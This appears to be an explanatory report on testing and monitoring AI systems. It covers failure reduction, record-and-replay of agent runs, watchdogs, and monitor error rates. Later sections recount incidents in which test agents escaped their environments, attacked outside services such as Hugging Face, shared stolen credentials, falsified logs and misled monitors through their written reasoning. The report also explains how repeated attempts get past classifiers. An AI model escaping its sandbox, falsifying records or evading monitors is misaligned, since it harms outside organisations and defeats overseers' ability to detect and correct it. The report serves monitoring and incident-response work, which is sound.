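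However, the fragment that ddmin finds may not be the only cause. When the researchers had a model reword only these fragments, an average of 52% of the refusals disappeared on one benchmark and 86% on another. A harmful case also needs a different kind of reduction, because a model can refuse the single word "kill" but cannot write a fake review from two or three stray words. The tester should therefore delete whole messages or sentences and check that the remaining request is still one the assistant should decline.

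### Grouping similar failures

After a few months, the company may have hundreds of cases, many of them the same failure in different words. Developers usually group crashes by stack trace, but a fake review has none. The company could instead group its cases by request (everyone who asked for a review), by behaviour (every answer written under a false name) or by cause (every conversation in which correcting real text led the model to invent new text).

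Zhou, Zhang and colleagues grouped 994 fragments that had triggered refusals from GPT-5. They converted each fragment to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped those that were close together. To choose the number of groups, they used the silhouette index, which averages this score over all the fragments:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a fragment's average distance from the others in its group and b is its average distance from those in the nearest other group. The index favoured 15 groups, out of a permitted range of 5 to 20. The largest, "Illegal Behavior", had 124 fragments, and the smallest, "Gun Manufacturing", had 13. These are groups of subjects, and two refusals about guns may have different causes.

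The grouping also depends on the clustering method. Valle and colleagues examined robot failures whose positions had a standard deviation of only 5 cm. K-means, a common choice, split these failures into three groups, while another method put them all in one.

Grouping by cause would help developers most, but asking a judge to name the cause is unreliable. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, studied failed attempts at programming tasks. They restarted the agents from different points in each attempt and estimated the probability of success from each point. Four leading models also read the attempts and marked the first mistake. In 66% of cases, the probability of success did not drop at the marked step. A tester could likewise rerun the café conversation from several points to see where fake reviews become more likely.

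Alternatively, people can read a sample of failures and describe the causes. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) derived six causes this way from real conversations, then checked them against 2,000 others and found some failures that did not fit. If several cases improve after the same fix, that is also good evidence that they share a cause. The company should keep a few cases from each group and report each group separately, because 40 near-copies of the café case would otherwise dominate the overall pass rate.

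### The pass rule

One clean run of the short café conversation is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the unrepaired assistant also produces a clean run 60% of the time. The company needs to set the highest failure probability it will accept. IMDA argues that no universal threshold is possible, since a medical application needs a stricter standard than a general enquiry service.

To show with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 1%, the assistant must complete 299 runs without a failure. But an assistant with a failure probability of only 0.2% would fail this test 45% of the time. The company could instead allow one failure in 473 runs, which gives the same confidence. An assistant with a 0.2% failure probability would then pass 76% of the time. The company has to choose the rule before it starts testing, because switching to 473 runs after seeing a failure gives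 a bad version a second chance to pass.

A judge with a false-positive rate of 4% would wrongly flag about 12 of 299 harmless answers, so someone has to read the flagged answers before counting them as failures. The company should also add a harmless request to the test, such as correcting the spelling of a real review. Otherwise an assistant that refuses anything to do with reviews would pass.

### When old cases lose their value

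If the company trains the next version on the café conversation, a clean result may show only that the model has learned to handle that conversation. Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025) warn in *ASTRAL* that developers can train on published test prompts, which makes the prompts useless for testing, though they do not measure this effect. The subjects that test prompts cover also go out of date. Fentanyl, which they describe as the leading cause of drug deaths worldwide, appeared in only one of 839 drug-related entries in an older dataset.

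Ugarte and colleagues report that automatically generated prompts, some based on current news, revealed nearly twice as many unsafe answers as the same number of prompts from fixed datasets. But the generated prompts also used a wider range of writing styles and persuasion techniques, so their newness may explain only part of the difference.

To check whether a fix works more widely, the company can keep some cases from each group out of training. If the new version produces no fake reviews in 300 runs of the café case, but 24 in 300 runs of similar cases kept out of training, the fix has probably not solved the general problem. The original case is still worth running, because a later update could undo the fix. The tester should also let the new version write its own replies to the earlier messages, because it might never produce the recorded replies.

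### Rejudging stored outputs

The judge will change too. Suppose the old judge flagged 20 of 50 answers from the old assistant, and a new judge flags 12 of 50 from the new assistant. The measured failure rate has fallen from 40% to 24%, but if the new judge also flags only 12 of the old assistant's 50 answers, the whole drop could come from the change of judge.

The company can make this comparison only if it has saved all 50 answers, including those that passed, because the new judge may catch failures that the old one missed. It should also keep the old labels alongside the new ones.

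### Storing personal and dangerous content

The café conversation contains the owner's name and a real customer's review. The tester can replace these with invented details, but even a small change in wording can affect how often the model fails, so the edited case needs new runs. If the edited case no longer produces the harmful output, the company may have to keep the original for a limited time and let only a few people access it.

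If a model gave instructions for making a poison, the regression test needs the request and the pass rule, but not the answer. But nobody can rejudge the answer later unless the company keeps it. The company could store dangerous answers in a separate encrypted store and put only an identifier and a label in the main test suite. Material that is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children, cannot go in either place.

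Stored cases can also end up in training data by accident. If the company puts the same random marker in every file, it can search for the marker before training and remove any cases it finds.

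## Experiments on replaying recorded agent runs

An agent's failures are harder to reproduce than those of the café's assistant, which only wrote text, because an agent's tool results can also change between runs. Suppose a customer asks a brokerage's agent to sell $1,000 of a stock. The program sends the request to the model, and the model outputs a call to the order tool. The program runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which writes a confirmation. An agent run is a chain of these model and tool calls, together with the program's routing decisions about what to do next, such as retrying a failed call or passing the task to another agent.

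*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) says that agents fixing problems in software projects often take more than 40 steps. If each of 40 steps had a 98% chance of going the same way again, the whole run would repeat only 45% of the time. The paper also says that developers still lack practical tools for replaying failures reliably enough for regression tests.

Record and replay avoids this problem. During the original run, a recorder saves the result of every model call and tool call. When the tester later runs the program again, each of these calls returns the saved result instead of a new one.

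### Conditions for a faithful replay

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built SymTrace, a recorder for systems in which several agents work together. They give four conditions for a faithful replay:

1. The task, the starting state, the code and the settings are the same as in the original run.
2. Between calls, the program is deterministic, so the same state and the same results always lead to the same next step.
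3. The recorder has captured every model answer, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the run.
4. The replay returns a saved result only if the program is making the same request at the same point in the run. It also checks each reproduced step against the original.

The fourth condition can reveal that one of the others has been broken. For example, if the program puts today's date in a prompt, the request will differ from the recorded one, and SymTrace will stop at the first difference.

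Even a faithful replay does not repeat the effects of the original tool calls. If the agent created a calendar entry, the replay returns the saved confirmation but does not add the entry to the calendar. If the tester then lets the agent continue live, the agent won't find the entry if it looks for it. To prevent this, the tester has to restore the calendar first or repeat the original call in a test account.

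Luan and colleagues tested SymTrace on 536 failed attempts at web tasks. People had marked the step where each attempt went wrong. SymTrace replayed everything before that step, then the agents continued live, with the model at temperature 0. All 6,159 replayed steps matched the originals. The same failure recurred in 81% of these attempts, compared with 68% when the agents restarted from the beginning.

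The remaining differences came partly from what happened after the replayed steps. In one case, three identical replays led to three different unsupported answers. In another, Wikipedia answered the agent's request in the original run but rejected it during the replay because it had received too many requests. A prompted judge decided whether each failure was the same as the original. An audit of 72 of its verdicts confirmed five errors, all of them recurrences that the judge missed, so the true recurrence rates may be slightly higher.

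Replay helped more when the failure came later. In the 71% of cases where SymTrace could reuse only two or three steps, its advantage over a full rerun was about 10 percentage points. When it could reuse nine or more steps, the advantage was 26 points.

### Running new code on an old failure

A developer who has changed the order tool wants to know whether the new version would have prevented the recorded failure. If every result comes from the record, the new code never runs. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe a program that lets the developer choose which parts run live.

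The developer first marks each function that calls the model, calls a tool or makes a routing decision. Chawla and Koul call these functions boundaries. Whenever the agent crosses a boundary, Chronicle saves an unchangeable record, called an envelope, of the input, the output and details such as the model version and sampling settings. Chronicle removes secrets such as passwords before saving. It also numbers the crossings of each boundary, so a loop that calls the model three times produces three separate envelopes.

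Chronicle can replay a run in two ways. In full replay, every boundary returns its recorded output. This tests the ordinary code between the boundaries without calling the model. In cut-point replay, the crossings that the developer selects run live with new code, and the others return their recorded outputs.

One of Chawla and Koul's examples involves a request to trade about $1,000 of a stock. The agent treats the dollar amount as a number of shares, and the order tool sells 1,000 shares for about $190,000. At $190 a share, it should have sold about five. To fix this, the developer adds a limit on the value of an order. The cut-point test then has four steps:

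1. The first model call returns its recorded output, an order for 1,000 shares.
2. The order tool runs live with the new code and refuses the order.
3. The second model call runs live and responds to the refusal.
4. A structural assertion checks that the tool refused the order.

The test fails on the old code, which accepts the order, and passes on the new code. In a full replay, the tool would return its recorded report of a sale whether or not the developer had added the limit, so the same assertion would fail on both versions.

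Chronicle stops with an error if the agent crosses a recorded boundary more or fewer times than in the original run, but it can miss a change in the order of calls. If the developer forgets to mark a call, that call runs live without warning.

### Six incidents and 192 deliberate faults

Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six incidents, including the trade, a refund that took its amount from the order number, and the deletion of a production file. In all six, the cut-point test failed on the original code and passed on both the fixed code and a harmless edit. Full replay gave identical results in 20 repetitions.

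These results show that the mechanism works, but not how well it would find faults in practice. The model calls were simulated and always gave the same output, so the 20 identical repetitions are unsurprising. Chawla and Koul also wrote the incidents, fixes and assertions together. Chronicle does not yet record parallel tool calls or reproduce recorded errors, which would cause further problems with a real agent. In the trade test, a real model might also respond differently to the refusal each time, perhaps by splitting the order into smaller ones.

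To look for faults other than the missing limits, Chawla and Koul generated 192 mutants of the fixed tools. A mutant is a copy of the code with one small deliberate change, such as ">" replaced by "≥".

| Effect of the change | Mutants | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| No change in behaviour on the recorded input | 110 | 0 |
| Change only in details the assertion ignores, such as a status label | 31 | 0 |
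| Other changes in behaviour on the recorded input | 51 | 51 |

The tests therefore caught 51 (62%) of the 82 mutants that changed behaviour on the recorded input. None of the missed mutants would have allowed the recorded harmful action.

The 110 mutants in the first row show how little a single recording covers. If someone mistakenly raises a $10,000 limit to $100,000, the tool still rejects the recorded $190,000 order and the test passes, but the tool would now accept a $50,000 order. The developer could catch this error by adding copies of the recorded order with values just above and just below the limit. These extra tests would add little running time, since one pass over all six incidents took less than 4 milliseconds.

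### When a new model leaves the recorded path

Recorded results are less useful for testing a new model than for testing new code. If the old model looked up the customer's shares and the new one looks up the cash balance, the record contains no result for that call. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, says the tester needs an explicit rule for such calls. For example, the tester could end the test or return a result from a simulated account.

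In the experiments in *The Replay Gap* (2026), a different model took over partway through a recorded agent run. When the switch came early, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one in 74% to 77% of cases. In control runs that kept the same model, the first action differed in 6% or 35% of cases, depending on the model. Scoring the new model against the old log would have meant judging 92% to 97% of its later decisions against a situation that never arose. After an early switch, the rest of the run therefore has to take place live, in a test environment whose state changes with the agent's actions.

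### What counts as the same run

Khatchadourian sets out five levels at which a tester can compare two runs.

| What the tester compares | Example of a difference |
|---|---|
| Final decision | The agent dismisses an alert that it escalated before |
| Which tools the agent used | It checks the customer's profile in only one run |
| Order and number of tool calls | It repeats a search |
| Arguments of the calls | It looks up a different customer |
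| Results of the calls | The same lookup returns different data |

Agreement between runs can depend greatly on what is compared, such as the decisions or the sequence of tools. In one of Khatchadourian's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 invented data problems three times each. All three decisions agreed in 84% of the cases, but the sequence of tools was the same in only 26%. In a case about a negative trade price, the recorded decision was "quarantine" every time, but the agent called the tool that alerts a person in only one of the three runs. The 84% may be too high, because the software recorded "quarantine" by default when it could not find a decision in the agent's answer.

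Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, compared replays with the original runs at several levels. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for messages, music, payments and other tasks, which agents operate by writing code. They took all 71 failed runs from an archive and ran the recorded code again in fresh copies of AppWorld, without calling a model. They replayed each run twice under the declared settings, which included a random seed, and twice more with the random-number generator also reset before every step, for a total of 284 replays.

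The table shows how many of the 71 runs matched the original in both replays.

| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

One run never finished, so its final database and verdict are unknown.

Resetting the generator produced 26 more matches under the strictest comparison, but only four more when Liu and Lu ignored the printed output. Most of the difference came from login tokens, the codes that the apps issue when a user logs in, because their text depends partly on random numbers. Under the declared settings, 25 runs printed different text about a token's expiry, but 24 of them still ended with the right database changes and verdict. In the four runs that account for the remaining gap, the phone app's database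 contained different data, although the printed output and the verdict matched.

A tester who only wants to reproduce the final state could therefore ignore the tokens' text. This is riskier if a live agent will continue from the replay, because the agent might read the text and act differently. All 71 runs came from one 2024 version of GPT-4o in an old version of AppWorld, so the match rates may not apply to other agents.

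### State that the outputs do not show

A replay can match the original on all these checks and still differ in ways that affect what happens next. Liu and Lu found this in a 65-step run that included 20 logins. With or without the resets, the replay matched the original's printed output, database changes and verdict, but the random-number generators were in different states.

To see whether this mattered, Liu and Lu added an instruction to the end of both replays to send a password-reset code to a fixed email address. The app returned the same success message in both, but the databases now differed because the app had generated different codes. When Liu and Lu gave both generators the same seed before the instruction, the databases matched.

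Both codes could be valid, so this difference may be harmless. A second test on the same run had a clearer effect. The 20 logins had produced 20 different tokens under the declared settings, but only one token, repeated each time, with the resets. Liu and Lu made both replays log out with the latest token and then try to change a playlist with the first. The app refused the change in the replay with the resets, because logging out had cancelled the only token, but allowed it in the other replay, where the first token was still valid. A developer who tested a fix from the end of this run could therefore get either result, depending on which replay they used, even though both replays had passed every check.

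Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found a similar fault in snapshots, which are saved copies of a run's state. In their test environment, tools failed at random 5% or 20% of the time, but the snapshots did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored each of 24 snapshots five times and continued with a fixed script instead of a model. The five copies always agreed, but they differed from the original run for nine of the 24 snapshots at the lower failure rate and for 20 at the higher one. Saving the position in the random sequence removed every difference.

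The final grade never changed, because the script retried failed calls until they succeeded. A tester who compared only grades, or only the restored copies with each other, would have found nothing wrong. Testers have to compare the replays with the original run, at the level of detail that matters for the next test.

### Letting the model choose again

A tester may also want to know whether the model would make the same choices again. The program described in *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports an action-match rate, which is how often the model repeats the recorded action. It does not guarantee exact reproduction of model calls. A model that repeats 39 of 40 actions has a rate of 97.5%, but the action that changed could be the harmful one, so testers should also report whether the harmful step recurred.

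Shah does not report a measured action-match rate. A very small test by Pakhomov and Nijkamp shows how much the service can affect whether a replay matches the original text. When they sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, none of the four answers matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 did. Action-match rates should usually be higher than text-match rates, because a model can word its reasoning differently and still call the same tool.

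Shah's program also looks for the step that caused a failure. Like the study of failed programming tasks described earlier, it restarts the run from different points and estimates how likely the outcome is from each. In one example, a customer's message contains hidden instructions to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on a refund, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation.

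A restart lets every later step change too, so restarting at the lookup might prevent the refund even if nothing was wrong with the lookup. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a new choice still changes the outcome, which in this example is the decision to refund. The method can miss that step if it takes too few samples. If a new choice at a late step would prevent the refund 10% of the time, all five of five samples would still end in the refund 59% of the time. Shah checked the method only on small artificial models with known causes.

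Chance can also make a useless repair look effective, because a failed run may succeed by luck when it is repeated. In one task, an agent had to work out how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, but the web pages it retrieved lacked the data. On a rerun, the agent gave the accepted answer of 30% but said it had relied on general weather patterns. Successful runs can likewise fail by chance. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once.

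A test of a repair therefore needs a control. Luan and colleagues replayed the 536 failures up to a suspicious step and added an instruction based on what had gone wrong there, and 20% of them succeeded. Only 3.7% succeeded when the replay added a general instruction at a random step. Both groups had one attempt each, so extra chances to succeed cannot explain the difference. The experiment does not separate the effect of choosing a better step from that of giving a better instruction.

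### Replay and the failure probability

Developers can replay a recorded output to see what the surrounding code does with it, but they need to sample the model afresh to measure how often it produces that output. If a developer replayed the order for 1,000 shares a thousand times, the old tool would sell the shares every time, whether the model places such an order in 60% of runs or in one run in 10,000.

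For an agent that places a single order, the chance of harm is

P(harm) = Σ Pr(a) × g(a)

where the sum runs over all the harmful orders a that the model might place. Pr(a) is the probability that the model places order a, and g(a) is 1 if the tool carries it out and 0 if the tool refuses. A cut-point test finds g(a) for one recorded order. Repeated model calls are needed to estimate Pr(a).

Suppose the model confuses dollars with shares 2% of the time, whatever the size of the request, and the new tool refuses orders above $10,000. The tool blocks the recorded order, so the regression test passes. But if a customer asks to sell $50 of the stock, the model may try to sell 50 shares, worth $9,500, and the tool will accept the order. If a quarter of requests are for $50 or less and the rest are for $60 or more, the fix reduces the chance of harm from 2% to 0.5%, but replaying only the recorded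 order would not reveal the remaining failures.

If the developer retrains the model instead of changing the tool, replaying the old model's order doesn't show whether the retraining worked. The developer needs to run the new model as many times as when testing for any other rare failure.

Replay can reduce the compute needed for this sampling. The tester replays a long run up to the model call that went wrong, samples that call 100 times and passes each result to the tool in a test account. The results give an estimate of the failure probability from that point, which may be very different from the probability for a whole run. If 40% of the new answers are harmful but the agent reaches that point in only 5% of runs, this path leads to a harmful answer in 2% of runs. To find out how often the agent reaches that point, and whether it also fails in other ways, the tester has to start some runs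 from the beginning.

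## Logs and watchdogs in deployed systems

A tester can rerun a prompt or replay an agent's run only if someone has noticed the failure and the system recorded it. In a service with millions of users, nobody reads most conversations, so developers use watchdogs, which are separate processes that monitor a running system and raise an alarm or stop it when they detect a specified condition.

### Timers and limits

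The classic watchdog is a timer in a small computer, such as the computer that controls a car's brakes. The timer counts down from, say, two seconds, and the program has to reset it before it reaches zero. If the program freezes, the resets stop and the timer restarts the computer. The timer detects only missing resets, so it works without any information about what the program is for.

An agent doing harm, such as deleting the wrong files, keeps calling tools and receiving results, so it would reset the timer as regularly as an agent doing its job. During tests at OpenAI in 2026, agents took over an internal service on 26 June and used it so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. The outage led staff to discover the takeover nine days after it began.

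Developers can also limit an agent's time, spending or number of actions, for example by stopping it after an hour, $20 of computing or 200 tool calls. These limits are easy to enforce, need no judge, and work well against loops and harm that builds up slowly. In four incidents that Anthropic describes, models attacked outside systems during runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours. An eight-hour limit would have cut all of these runs short, but it would also have ended legitimate work on any task that takes longer. None of these limits would have stopped the brokerage agent that sold 1,000 shares by mistake, because the sale took only one call.

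To catch that order, a watchdog can check the agent's actions against an exact rule, such as a maximum order value, or pass them to a judge. It can do this before each action takes place or afterwards, by reading the log. Checking first can prevent the harm, but every false alarm interrupts someone's work. If a monitor wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 63% of harmless runs that take 1,000 actions.

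Developers also have to decide what happens after a block. A classifier that Anthropic built for its test environments in August 2026 ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The classifier in the auto mode of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, denies the action but lets the agent try something else. When Anthropic tested this classifier on one of the four incidents, the model often tried a similar action after a denial and was blocked again. Repeated attempts make it more likely that the classifier will miss one. If it catches 90% of attempts and its errors are independent, an agent that tries ten times will get through at least once 65% of the time.

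### Two stages and a person

A good judge takes too much compute to run on every exchange, and a lighter one raises too many false alarms when harm is rare. Developers can screen every exchange with the lighter judge, run the better judge on what it flags, and have a person read what the better judge flags.

Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, so a million exchanges include 100 harmful ones. The screen flags 95% of the harmful exchanges and 2% of the harmless ones, and sends those it flags to the judge. Of these, the judge flags 80% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

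| Stage | Exchanges checked | Harmful ones flagged | Harmless ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 1,000,000 | 95 | 19,998 |
| Judge | 20,093 | 76 | 200 |

This leaves 276 alarms, which a person could review in 23 hours at five minutes each. Without the judge, reviewing everything the screen flags would take almost 1,700 hours. If the judge costs 50 times as much per exchange as the screen, screening every exchange and judging only the flagged ones costs about 4% as much as judging them all. But the screen and judge together miss 24 of the 100 harmful exchanges.

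The judge's false-positive rate is the most doubtful of these assumptions. The screen sends the judge the harmless exchanges that look most harmful, and judges often share errors, so the judge might flag 10% of these exchanges instead of 1%. The person would then receive 2,076 alarms, of which fewer than 4% would be real, and would need over four working weeks to read them.

People also miss failures. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find faulty training environments, and human reviewers have sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives. If the person in the example wrongly dismissed one real alarm in ten, the whole system's recall would fall from 76% to 68%.

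In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, the saved records of runs, for cases in which its models had attacked outside systems. The search had two stages. The first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude reviewed in the second. The search found four incidents, involving seven runs, all of which Anthropic already knew about. If a single judge with a false-positive rate of 0.01% had reviewed every transcript instead, it would have raised about 48,000 false alarms.

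The search found all four known incidents, but this result is consistent with a recall as low as 47%. Anthropic designed the search after finding these incidents, so the search may be better at detecting them than other incidents.

### Error rates that developers publish

Developers publish some figures for the classifiers that guard their products, but outsiders can seldom check them. Anthropic's researchers reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that classifiers aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage version that refused 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 exchanges per million, most of them presumably harmless.

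Anthropic also tested several monitors on transcripts of three of its four incidents. It had not used these monitors during the original runs. The table shows roughly what share of each model's turns or actions they flagged.

| Monitor | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for cyberattacks | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 55% | 66% | 7% |
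| Monitor that reads logs afterwards | 50% | 1% | no figure, but flagged |

The first row looks best, but its classifiers flag hacking whether or not the target is permitted, and all three models were taking part in hacking exercises. Anthropic does not use these classifiers in such exercises because they flag too much. Auto mode has instructions to allow intended exercise activity, which may explain why it missed most of the internal model's actions. Anthropic says its newer blocking monitors catch these behaviours reliably, but it built them after the incidents.

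OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The claim may be true, but OpenAI made it with hindsight. It also did not give the system's false-alarm rate, which matters because a monitor that raised an alarm every hour could have given the same warning.

Even an accurate classifier detects nothing if it isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in coverage that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. An absence of alarms can mean that the conversations are harmless or that the classifier is missing. To tell which, a developer can send a known harmful test message through each channel every hour and raise an alarm if the classifier doesn't flag it. This test serves as a watchdog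 timer for the classifier. OpenAI says it is adding similar automated tests to check that its controls are working.

### How OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Dubach, citing Hugging Face's timeline, writes that the agents entered its production systems on 11 July and that the company cut off their access on 13 July.

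Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). These logs showed that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face still did not know when it disclosed the attack on 16 July.

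OpenAI had received warnings before the attack. On 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and gaining unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced the activity to the right evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the outage of 4 July, they took the affected service offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Incident managers did not yet realise that the agents' messages were important.

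At least two automatic alarms had therefore worked before the attack began. Requiring staff to stop the tests after such an alarm would have helped more than a more sensitive monitor.

The alarm that finally exposed the agents went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It concerned activity inside OpenAI's own systems that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its records contained the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI could then link its agents to the attack, nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems.

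OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. After a severe alarm, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also working on another kind of watchdog timer, which stops an evaluation if no staff respond.

A notification after 30 minutes may be too late. On 11 July, agents were sharing Hugging Face's credentials with each other 26 minutes after they first obtained confidential data from its systems. Preventing harm that happens this quickly requires a monitor that can block actions by itself.

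### How Anthropic found its incidents

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic found three incidents by rereading old logs. The company began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

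In one incident, an Anthropic model published a harmful package on PyPI, a public collection of Python software. PyPI's automatic security checks removed it in less than an hour, which protected later users. But the checks did not lead anyone to Anthropic, and the company learned what its model had done only from its own transcripts.

Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 10% sample of runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six runs involved in the three incidents, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem. US Representative Casar's office argues in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic says that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the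 problem sooner.

The July review also missed an incident. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its first search had overlooked, including a fourth incident, from January. The judge had never received these transcripts. A monitor's recall on the logs it receives therefore does not account for incidents in logs that the search missed.

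### How far to trust the logs

An agent's log usually contains its actions, their results and the reasoning the model wrote before each action, and any of these can mislead. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face incident. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of the record so that it showed different commands from the ones that had run.

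OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two reports may describe different copies of the logs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to verify it. Developers can reduce the risk by recording tool calls and network traffic outside the environment the agent controls and comparing that record with the transcript.

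The written reasoning is harder to verify, because no outside record exists of what a model considered. It can still be very useful, as when OpenAI found that its models very explicitly described attempts to deceive the grader in their reasoning. But the reasoning can also mislead a judge into treating a harmful action as harmless. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, although it was attacking real systems. Anthropic's log monitor treated this claim as true and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and results, it flagged about 50%.

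Removing the reasoning from every log would cause other failures, because the same monitor caught the internal research model's attack only because the model's reasoning described the harm. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm. This would have caught all three incidents, but it roughly doubles the cost and adds false alarms.

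Written reasoning may also become less informative as models change. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it warned that the model's reasoning was substantially less "monitorable" than that of earlier models, meaning it contained less of the information needed to detect misbehaviour. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as saying that Astra did significantly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

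OpenAI also said that models like Astra could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests that instructed Astra to evade them, so it does not show how often Astra would try unprompted. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in unrelated text. It also says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, though the violations that do occur could still be harder to catch.

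If a new model's reasoning reveals less, the monitor may log fewer alarms even though the model commits as many violations as the old one. A developer who changes models therefore has to measure the monitor's recall again.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. The companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure has been seriously and irreversibly disrupted.

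The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

For most high-risk systems, the Act does not list exactly what a log must contain. A company might record that a conversation took place and that a filter passed it, without saving the full text or the model's settings. Such a log could help an inspector, but a tester could not reproduce the answer from it.

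The reporting deadlines start only when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so they do not speed up detection. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. Anthropic found its January incident in August, and could not have done so if it had deleted its transcripts after six months. That incident occurred in internal tests, which the Act's logging duty is not aimed at.

### Failures that nobody noticed

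Case reports cover only failures that someone noticed and disclosed. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them.

First accounts of an incident can also be incomplete. On 30 July, eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had also accessed accounts on four other services. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. That count is a minimum, and it can't be converted into a failure rate because nobody knows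 how many comparable runs there were.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals they cannot all see. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ cases, and m cases appear in both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Anthropic's first review found three incidents, and its search of 481 million transcripts found four, including those three. The formula gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that no others remain. But the searches were not independent, because both looked for models that had reached the internet and both relied on transcripts. Neither would find an incident that left no trace in the transcripts.

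A developer can measure a monitor's recall more directly by planting artificial failures in the logs. If the monitor flags 45 of 50, its recall on failures of that kind is probably between 79% and 96%. This test covers only the kinds of failure the developer thought to plant. Reading a random sample of transcripts could reveal other kinds, but is impractical for very rare incidents. The sample would need about 45 million transcripts to have a 50% chance of including at least one of Anthropic's seven runs.

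Reviewers can do better by starting with the runs most likely to go wrong. In OpenAI's evaluation, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. Of the tasks that the agents discussed in their unauthorised messages, 93% were unsolved ones. On average, each unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as each of the others. A reviewer who began with runs on unsolved tasks would have found the messages after reading far fewer transcripts.
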